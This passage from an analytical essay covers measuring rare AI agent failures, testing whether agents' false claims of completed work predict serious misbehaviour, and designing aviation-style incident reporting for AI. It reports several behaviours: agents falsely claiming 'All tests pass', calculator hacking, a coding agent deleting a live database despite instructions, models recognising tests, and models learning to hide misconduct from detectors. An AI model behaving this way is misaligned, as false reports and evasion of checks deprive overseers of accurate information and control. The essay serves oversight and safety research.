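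They measured it for each request in a small sample, then used the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set. The method relies on a pattern that Jones and colleagues found in many sets of requests. Suppose the top 1 in 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the top 1 in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, while the requests have become ten times rarer. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in rarity, it will be about 2.7 for the top 1 in 10,000 and 1.8 for the top 1 in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then get a harmful answer almost 2% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the worst of 1,000.

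In mathematical terms, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, and a and b are the line's slope and intercept. The line is then extended to rarer requests. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

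Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, but it is good enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one. They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. This is closer to serious misbehaviour by agents, though they warn that a model's answers may not reflect what it would do in an open-ended task.

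Jones and colleagues used the probability of harmful answers to forecast harmful answers on more requests of the same kind. They did not use one behaviour to predict another. To apply their method to sabotage, a developer would have to measure the probability of sabotage itself in each test situation. The developer could not set a threshold for sabotage from the fact that an agent has a 10% chance of overclaiming. The method's success is therefore not evidence that overclaims foreshadow anything, but the method is a more direct way to estimate the risk that overclaims might indicate.

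### What later research has added

Extending the line can fail badly if the small sample lacks the most dangerous kind of request. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user requests marked as toxic, forecasting how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. If one request in a hundred million breaks a model's safeguards, ten billion requests in real use will contain about a hundred of them, but a test of a million will probably contain none, and no method of extending the line can recover that missing information.

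Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In a password-guarding game and a simple simulated world with traps, this training cut the forecasts' squared error by factors of 14 to 60. Both settings are much simpler than an agent's work in a company's systems.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates small probabilities of harmful answers by sampling from a less safe copy of a model and correcting for the difference between the two. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and the original model is a thousand times less likely to give each of them. Each harmful answer then counts as a thousandth, so the estimate for the original is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

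The correction may miss the failures that matter if the unsafe copy fails in different ways from the original. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared several methods with direct counts of failures in computer code. Estimates from this kind of correction were sometimes far too low where the altered model's samples covered the original's failures least well. They could also be far too high when one rare failure happened to appear and dominated the result. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) removes the need for examples of the failure when training an unsafe version of an agent's model.

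Williams and colleagues estimated how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary use. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. For behaviours whose rates later changed by at least half, this method, called deployment simulation, correctly predicted whether they would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it among the company's current measures.

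The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. The method is also of little use for very rare disasters, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

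### A study that would test the claim

The work by Williams and colleagues is still a useful model because they published their predictions and scoring method before looking at the results. A study of overclaims should do the same. If researchers tested 20 kinds of small error and none was linked to serious misbehaviour, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level, assuming the tests were independent. They should therefore decide in advance what counts as an overclaim, which kinds to count separately and what result would be evidence against a link. They should define serious misbehaviour by what the agent did, such as disabling a monitor or destroying data, so that one false statement can't count as both the warning and the outcome.

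Publishing the plan also exposes mistakes. Williams and colleagues had entered one of the older model's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which made their method look better. After they corrected it, they had no evidence that their forecasts were better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same. Researchers studying overclaims should compare their forecasts with a similarly simple baseline, such as a forecast that uses only the difficulty of the task.

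The study should cover every run in a fixed period, including those that crashed or that users abandoned. Researchers would search all of them for serious misbehaviour rather than rely on staff reports, because staff miss or leave out so much. They could then check for overclaims in only the runs with serious misbehaviour and a random sample of, say, 2,000 runs without it. If agents overclaimed in 20% of runs with serious misbehaviour and 10% of the others, researchers would need about 85 runs with serious misbehaviour to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

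To avoid hindsight bias, the people who look for overclaims shouldn't know which runs ended badly. Researchers could cut off the log of each run that ended badly just before the misbehaviour began, cut off the other logs at similar points, and mix them all together. This would also prevent a lie that covered up the misbehaviour from being counted as a warning of it.

Task difficulty could produce a link by itself. Suppose agents carry out 10 million runs, and overclaims have no connection with serious misbehaviour within either easy or hard tasks:

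| | Runs | Runs with an overclaim | Serious runs | Serious runs with an overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 8,000,000 | 400,000 (5%) | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Hard tasks | 2,000,000 | 600,000 (30%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| All tasks | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 (10%) | 120 | 31 (26%) |

Across all tasks, runs with an overclaim are about three times as likely to involve serious misbehaviour as runs without one, but only because agents both overclaim and misbehave more often on hard tasks. The developer would learn more from the difficulty of the task, which it could estimate before the run. Longer runs also give agents more chances to make false statements and, as OpenAI found with its long-running model, to take unwanted actions. Researchers should therefore compare runs of similar tasks that had lasted equally long at the point where they cut the logs.

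Researchers testing the alarm should also measure the time between the first overclaim and the first serious act. If the typical gap is five minutes and staff take twenty to respond, the alarm must pause the agent automatically to prevent harm. A correct warning that comes too late should count as a miss.

The hardest part would be collecting enough runs with serious misbehaviour without letting agents do real damage. Ordinary tests may be a poor substitute, because models can often tell that they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked a copy of GPT-5.2 to judge whether its logs came from tests or real use, it recognised at least 98.9% of the logs in each group of standard tests as tests, and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests.

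A more promising option is to replay real tasks with simulated tools, so that an agent can try to delete a database without doing any damage. Williams and colleagues did this with coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, using another AI model to supply the results of the agent's commands. When that model had access to the original log, the code and records of past commands, an AI judge shown a real and a simulated version picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. Researchers could run such tasks millions of times, but a simulation built from past work might leave out the unusual situations in which agents do the most harm.

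Finally, researchers should test any link they find on a model version that wasn't used to find it. They would set the alarm's threshold using existing versions, publish predictions of how many runs with serious misbehaviour it would catch in the next version and how many false alarms it would raise, and then count both. If the alarm worked only on the versions used to design it, they would have learned about those versions' habits, not about overclaims in general.

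## How should the reporting of small agent errors be designed?

Developers can learn from small errors only if someone records them and someone else acts on the records. Aviation has tried to arrange this for half a century. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a controller's instruction, descended too early on the way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. *ASRS*, a NASA paper on incident reporting, recounts that a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier. The crew told their company, which warned its own pilots but had no means of warning other airlines.

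### What made reporting work in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association. The airline pilots' union objected to sending reports to the FAA, which could punish its members. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no such power, began receiving the reports instead, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

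The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Anyone may report a hazard, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants. NASA stamps the strip with the reporter's name on it and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. It also removes identifying details from the rest of the report. The FAA may not ask who filed a report or use it to punish anyone. These protections do not cover reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on with the names included.

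Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, distinguishes two kinds of protection. With "use immunity", the authorities can't use the report against the person who filed it. With "transactional immunity", the person also escapes punishment for the act itself. Reynard, then director of ASRS, thought a reporting system might manage without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

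The FAA offers transactional immunity only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have reported this one within ten days. Even then, the FAA may record the violation, and it can act on evidence it gets from elsewhere.

These conditions are an example of a just culture, a reporting policy that does not punish honest error but still holds people to account for recklessness. A pilot who mishears an altitude and reports the mistake will usually avoid a penalty, but reporting does not protect a pilot who deliberately flies too low.

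Reporters also hear back. In Reynard's time, they received a letter of thanks and a safety newsletter within days. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and may send an alert to whoever can fix the problem. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots could miss in bad weather. By the end of 2023, NASA had sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports, though it can't order anyone to act on them.

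NASA warns that ASRS reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air. The FAA advises using them to find hazards rather than to study trends, because people differ in what they notice and choose to report. The evidence that ASRS improves safety comes mainly from examples like the painted cross, which don't show how many accidents it has prevented.

Hospitals copied the practice of collecting error reports more successfully than the practice of responding to them. Woodier found that the response was often just a new or updated policy. A developer that adds a "report a problem" button without deciding who must respond could easily have the same problem.

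### Following one false "All tests pass"

If the company that runs the invoicing agent sets up a reporting system, it first has to decide what to report. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) finds that other security-critical sectors use clear criteria and include some events that hurt nobody. For example, US transport investigators require reports of certain malfunctions even when they cause no harm.

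The company could count an event as reportable if an agent describes work as done, correct or checked when its log doesn't support this, or if it tries to do something it has no permission to do, even if the attempt fails. The second criterion matters because the warnings before the Hugging Face breach were unauthorised actions. Neither criterion requires the reporter to guess what the agent intended.

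Overnight, an automated reviewer reads the invoicing log. It finds the claim "All tests pass" but no command that ran the tests, so it fills in a short form.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "All tests pass" |
| Evidence against it | The log shows a syntax check but no test run |
| Kind of error | Overclaim, origin unknown |
| Actual harm | None known |
| Potential harm | Customers receive wrong invoices (estimated) |
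| How caught | Log review, after the user had received the claim |
| Setting | Versions of the model and its software, tools, permissions |

The form borrows from a template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Reporters using it mark dates and other facts as known, estimated or unknown, and describe what the system did separately from why. They can also send an initial report and add to it later. But the template suits incidents that have already caused harm, because reporters must choose a type of harm and can't choose "none".

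The company should save the relevant part of the log with the form. EU law requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs for at least six months. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) warn that six months may be too short when an attacker compromises an agent gradually. An investigator looking for a slow change in an agent's overclaims would have the same problem.

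The next morning the user runs the tests, and they pass. The reviewer adds this result to the record but keeps the case open, because the agent had no basis for the claim when it made it.

#### Grading the harm

The company grades actual and potential harm separately. Potential harm is harder to grade, as Wright's railway study showed, but factual questions reduce the guesswork. In this example, the grade is the number of questions the reviewer answers with "yes".

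| False "All tests pass" about | Could the work go live without another check? | Could it affect people outside the team? | Would it take more than a day to undo? | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typo in a code comment | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| The invoicing program | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| A login system | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

If the code happens to work, none of the three cases causes any actual harm, but the company would still look at the login case first. It should also have two people independently grade some of the same reports, since people can disagree even on factual questions.

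The grade leaves out whether the agent knew its claim was false. Knowingly making a false claim about a typo does little damage, but it is better evidence of dishonesty than a misreading that leads to a thousand wrong invoices. A single score for damage and knowledge would hide this difference, so the company separately records any evidence that the agent knew.

#### Finding the true rate

The automated reviewer misses some overclaims and imagines others. To correct for this, people check random samples of both the runs it flagged and the runs it passed. Suppose they do this for two months:

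| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Runs the reviewer flagged | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged runs that people confirmed | 170 of 200 | 170 of 200 |
| Overclaims that people found in unflagged runs | 12 of 400 | 4 of 400 |
| Estimated runs with an overclaim | 9,560 | 9,400 |

In March, people confirmed 85% of the flagged runs they checked, which suggests 6,800 real overclaims among the 8,000 flagged runs. They also found overclaims in 3% of the unflagged runs they sampled, which suggests 2,760 more among the 92,000 unflagged runs. In April the reviewer raised 25% more flags, but the estimated total barely changed because the reviewer missed fewer overclaims.

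The samples are small, so the March estimate has a margin of error of about 1,600. But it is a rate with a known denominator, which ASRS can't provide. Testing whether overclaims precede serious misbehaviour would require such a rate.

#### Getting an answer

The report goes to a named engineer, who has ten working days to fix the problem or explain in writing why she won't. Ezell and colleagues suggest looking for causes in how developers built the system, the context it was working in, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The engineer replays the run and finds that the test program wasn't installed, so the agent had used the nearest tool it could find.

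She installs the test program and changes the surrounding software so that it holds back any claim about tests that has no test output attached. She does this instead of adding "always run the tests" to the agent's instructions, which would be much like rewriting a hospital policy. She then tells the user what she changed, and a colleague uses the next audit to check whether unsupported claims about tests have become rarer.

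#### Stopping a run

A report filed overnight comes too late for anyone to intervene in a run that is still in progress. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns that people come to treat plausible errors as normal. For risks that build up over a long interaction, it recommends explicit criteria for when a person should step in or the software should restrict what the agent may do.

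The company could have its software check the agent's claims during the run. After one unsupported claim, the software would prompt the agent for evidence. After a second, it would withdraw the agent's permission to change shared code, and after a third, it would pause the run until a person had looked at it.

The rule has to allow for the length of the run. If each statement independently has a 2% chance of being an overclaim, stopping a run at three overclaims would stop only 0.7% of runs with 20 statements but 76% of runs with 200. Counting only overclaims in the latest 20 statements would stop less than a quarter of the 200-statement runs.

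A single attempt to get round a restriction should be enough to stop a test run. OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June. With a rule agreed in advance, they would not have had to make that decision. In a test where agents are supposed to hack something, the rule would have to list the permitted targets, or it would stop every run.

### What staff, users and automated reviewers can report

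Staff reports are most useful for what logs don't contain, such as a team's habit of approving code without reading it. Staff need the same protection as pilots who report errors. An engineer who released code because she believed the agent's false claim should be able to report it without penalty. If she secretly switched off a compulsory check, filing a report shouldn't excuse her. If everyone on the team skips the check because it takes two hours, the company should fix the check before it considers punishing anyone.

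Users can report damage that appears after the run is over. They should only need to say which statement was wrong and whether they relied on it, without classifying the error as a confabulation or an overclaim. The company can add the technical details from the log if the user agrees to share it.

Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of eleven AI companies. Six explicitly described channels for reporting problems, and four described ways for staff to escalate concerns or blow the whistle. The companies may have other arrangements that they don't publish.

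According to NASA's paper, when reports stay inside one company, fear of liability can distort internal investigations, the company may suppress embarrassing findings, and other companies never learn the lesson. An independent body could collect reports from all developers, as NASA does for airlines. But there are far fewer leading AI developers than pilots, so removing a developer's name from a report may not hide its identity, especially if the report describes an unusual model.

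Automated reviewers can read every log and have no career to protect, but they can produce more alerts than people can handle. Sidhu and colleagues recommend merging duplicates and ranking alerts, but never suppressing severe alerts or new types of alert. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

A system that accepts reports from software also needs protection against abuse. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that agents should help collect and file incident reports, because developers can't see many of the effects their agents have elsewhere. Its proposal includes filters to keep out floods of spurious reports. The experts Pustozerova and colleagues consulted also warned that attackers could target the reporting system or use it to obtain private data.

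### Can an agent report its own errors?

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to answer a request and then admit its faults in a separate "confession". The model listed the instructions it should have followed, assessed whether it had followed them, and noted anything it was unsure about. Another AI model graded the confession only for honesty, and the confession could not affect the score for the original answer.

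Suppose the invoicing agent earns one point because a grader accepts its claim that all tests pass, and it can earn a second for an honest confession. If it admits that it ran no tests, it keeps the first point and earns the second. If it denies the problem, it earns the second point only if it also fools the judge of the confession.

If the agent lost the first point by admitting the fault, it would end up with only one. Denial would earn at least one point, and two if the judge believed it, so training would favour denial. The separate scores give the agent something like use immunity. The developer doesn't use the confession against the agent, but can still mark down the answer if the grader finds the fault independently, as the FAA can act on evidence from elsewhere.

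The researchers tested the model in situations designed to provoke it into making false statements, breaking instructions, reward hacking and scheming. It often confessed to faults that its answer had concealed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. Averaged across the tests, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess to about 22% of its misbehaviour.

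A confession can't reveal an error that the agent doesn't know about. If the invoicing agent had mistaken the syntax check for a test run, it could honestly report no errors. Confessions are therefore better at revealing statements the agent knew were false, which are also the small errors most likely to share a cause with serious misbehaviour. But an agent capable of sustained deception might learn to fool the judge. A confession at the end of a run comes too late to prevent damage, so a company would need to ask for confessions at intervals during long tasks.

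### How can developers learn from reports without teaching concealment?

A developer with thousands of labelled overclaims will be tempted to train the next model on them. Ezell and colleagues note that penalising the visible signs of misconduct can lead a model to hide it. The developer might then receive fewer reports of overclaims even though the model was no more honest.

One safeguard is to keep the reports in a separate store that the training team can't use without written approval. This follows the separation between NASA and the FAA, with an exception for urgent hazards. The developer gives up useful training examples, so users may have to put up with avoidable errors for longer. The original logs must also stay out of the training data, or the model could still be trained on the reported errors.

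The developer can still correct whatever produced the error. If a grader rewarded agents for writing "All tests pass", the developer can make the grader check whether the tests ran. That changes what training rewards without penalising an agent for revealing that it skipped the tests. But someone has to repair each kind of task, and this doesn't help much with work that a program can't check.

A developer that trains against overclaims can keep one detector out of training to check whether the model has become more honest. Suppose detectors A and B each find overclaims in 10% of a model's runs, and the developer uses only A in training. If A then finds overclaims in 2% of runs and B finds them in 9%, the model has mostly learned to avoid detection by A. If both find them in 2%, the model has probably become more honest, unless both detectors miss the same kinds of overclaims.

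The drawback is that the developer can't use B to improve the model, even if B is the better detector. B also becomes less independent over time. If the developer keeps rejecting versions that B flags and releases the first that passes, it is selecting for models that pass B, even though it never trained on B's results. The developer would need to replace B from time to time and continue the random human checks.

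Banning all training against overclaims would probably be a mistake, because users suffer from them every day. It makes more sense to train on some kinds of evidence and keep others out of training. The case for keeping confessions out is the strongest, since an agent that loses reward for confessing has a reason to stop.

### Do present laws and registries cover near misses?

Most of the rules that Sidhu and colleagues reviewed would not require a company to report the invoicing case.

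| Rule | What a company must report | Does it cover near misses? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control of a leading model that causes death or injury | Only some dangerous deception |

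The exception in SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. An agent's false report that "All tests pass" would almost never qualify. When an incident does qualify, the developer normally has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

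The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its ninth commitment covers reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Developers report near misses only as background to a serious incident, when data on them appear connected to it. This could help an investigator look for earlier signs, but regulators wouldn't receive reports of near misses that led to nothing, so they couldn't tell how often a sign was a false alarm.

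American companies also made voluntary commitments to the White House in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither step requires them to report near misses, but the minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, could add that requirement.

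The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses.

Public registries can't fill the gap, because they mostly contain events that somebody thought worth publishing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of events involving AI agents, each with a source and a supporting quotation. One describes a coding agent that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Of the 92 records in which a system failed without an attacker causing it, only five involved no real harm.

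The proportions are probably reversed among ordinary agent errors, since few of the failures that Tang and colleagues studied did any damage. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail, and recommend using it to find types of failure that safety tests leave out. One widely used test they examined covers only failures that an attacker triggers.

McGregor (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed a way for an older registry, the AI Incident Database, to handle minor and repeated events. Events that fall short of an incident would be recorded as "issues", and further cases with the same cause, system and type of harm as "variants" of the first. A company could record its agent's first false claim about tests as an issue and attach the next 500 as variants, instead of investigating each one separately.

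Some researchers want the law to require reports of every incident and near miss. That seems reasonable for unauthorised actions by leading models, since a company is unlikely to have too many to report. Overclaims are too common for this, so a law could instead require companies to publish audited rates and report individually only the cases with the greatest potential harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly suggests matching the paperwork to the severity of the event.

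### Overload, lawsuits and targets

ASRS gives some idea of what it would cost to process these reports. In its *Supporting Statement*, filed in 2025, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year and estimated that processing them would cost about $3 million, or $24 each. At that rate, a company with 100,000 overclaims a year would spend $2.4 million on processing, in addition to the cost of any fixes.

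NASA limits its workload by analysing only some reports in depth. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% reach the database. An AI company could likewise have people read only the reports with high potential harm, evidence of a knowing falsehood or an unauthorised action, plus a random sample of the rest.

They may overlook a pattern among minor cases. Reynard wrote that his staff had stopped calling any report trivial, because reports that seemed unimportant alone could reveal a real problem together. The company should therefore keep every report in searchable form and use software to look for clusters, such as a sudden run of false claims about one tool.

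Companies may also fear creating evidence against themselves. A record of 500 false claims about tests could help a customer prove that the company knew about a fault and sold the product anyway. NASA destroys original reports, but if an AI company destroyed its logs, incidents would be impossible to investigate and the company might be breaking the law.

Legislators could instead offer a form of use immunity, under which a customer's lawyer couldn't use the near-miss report in court but could still obtain the log and other evidence of what happened. The protection should lapse if the company ignored a serious hazard, or reporting would become a way to avoid responsibility. Even this limited protection may make it harder for injured customers to prove what the company knew.

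Managers could also spoil the system by making the number of reports a target. Staff will learn not to file reports if their manager's bonus depends on having fewer, and may file trivial ones if it depends on having more. Even an honest count would mislead if the company's agents did twice as much work as the year before. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that raw counts can't distinguish more harmful systems from more widely used ones.

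It is safer to judge managers by how many reports were answered on time and whether the same error recurred after a fix. Managers can manipulate these figures too, for example by closing reports without solving the problem, so someone outside the team should reopen a random sample of closed reports each month and check that the fix works.
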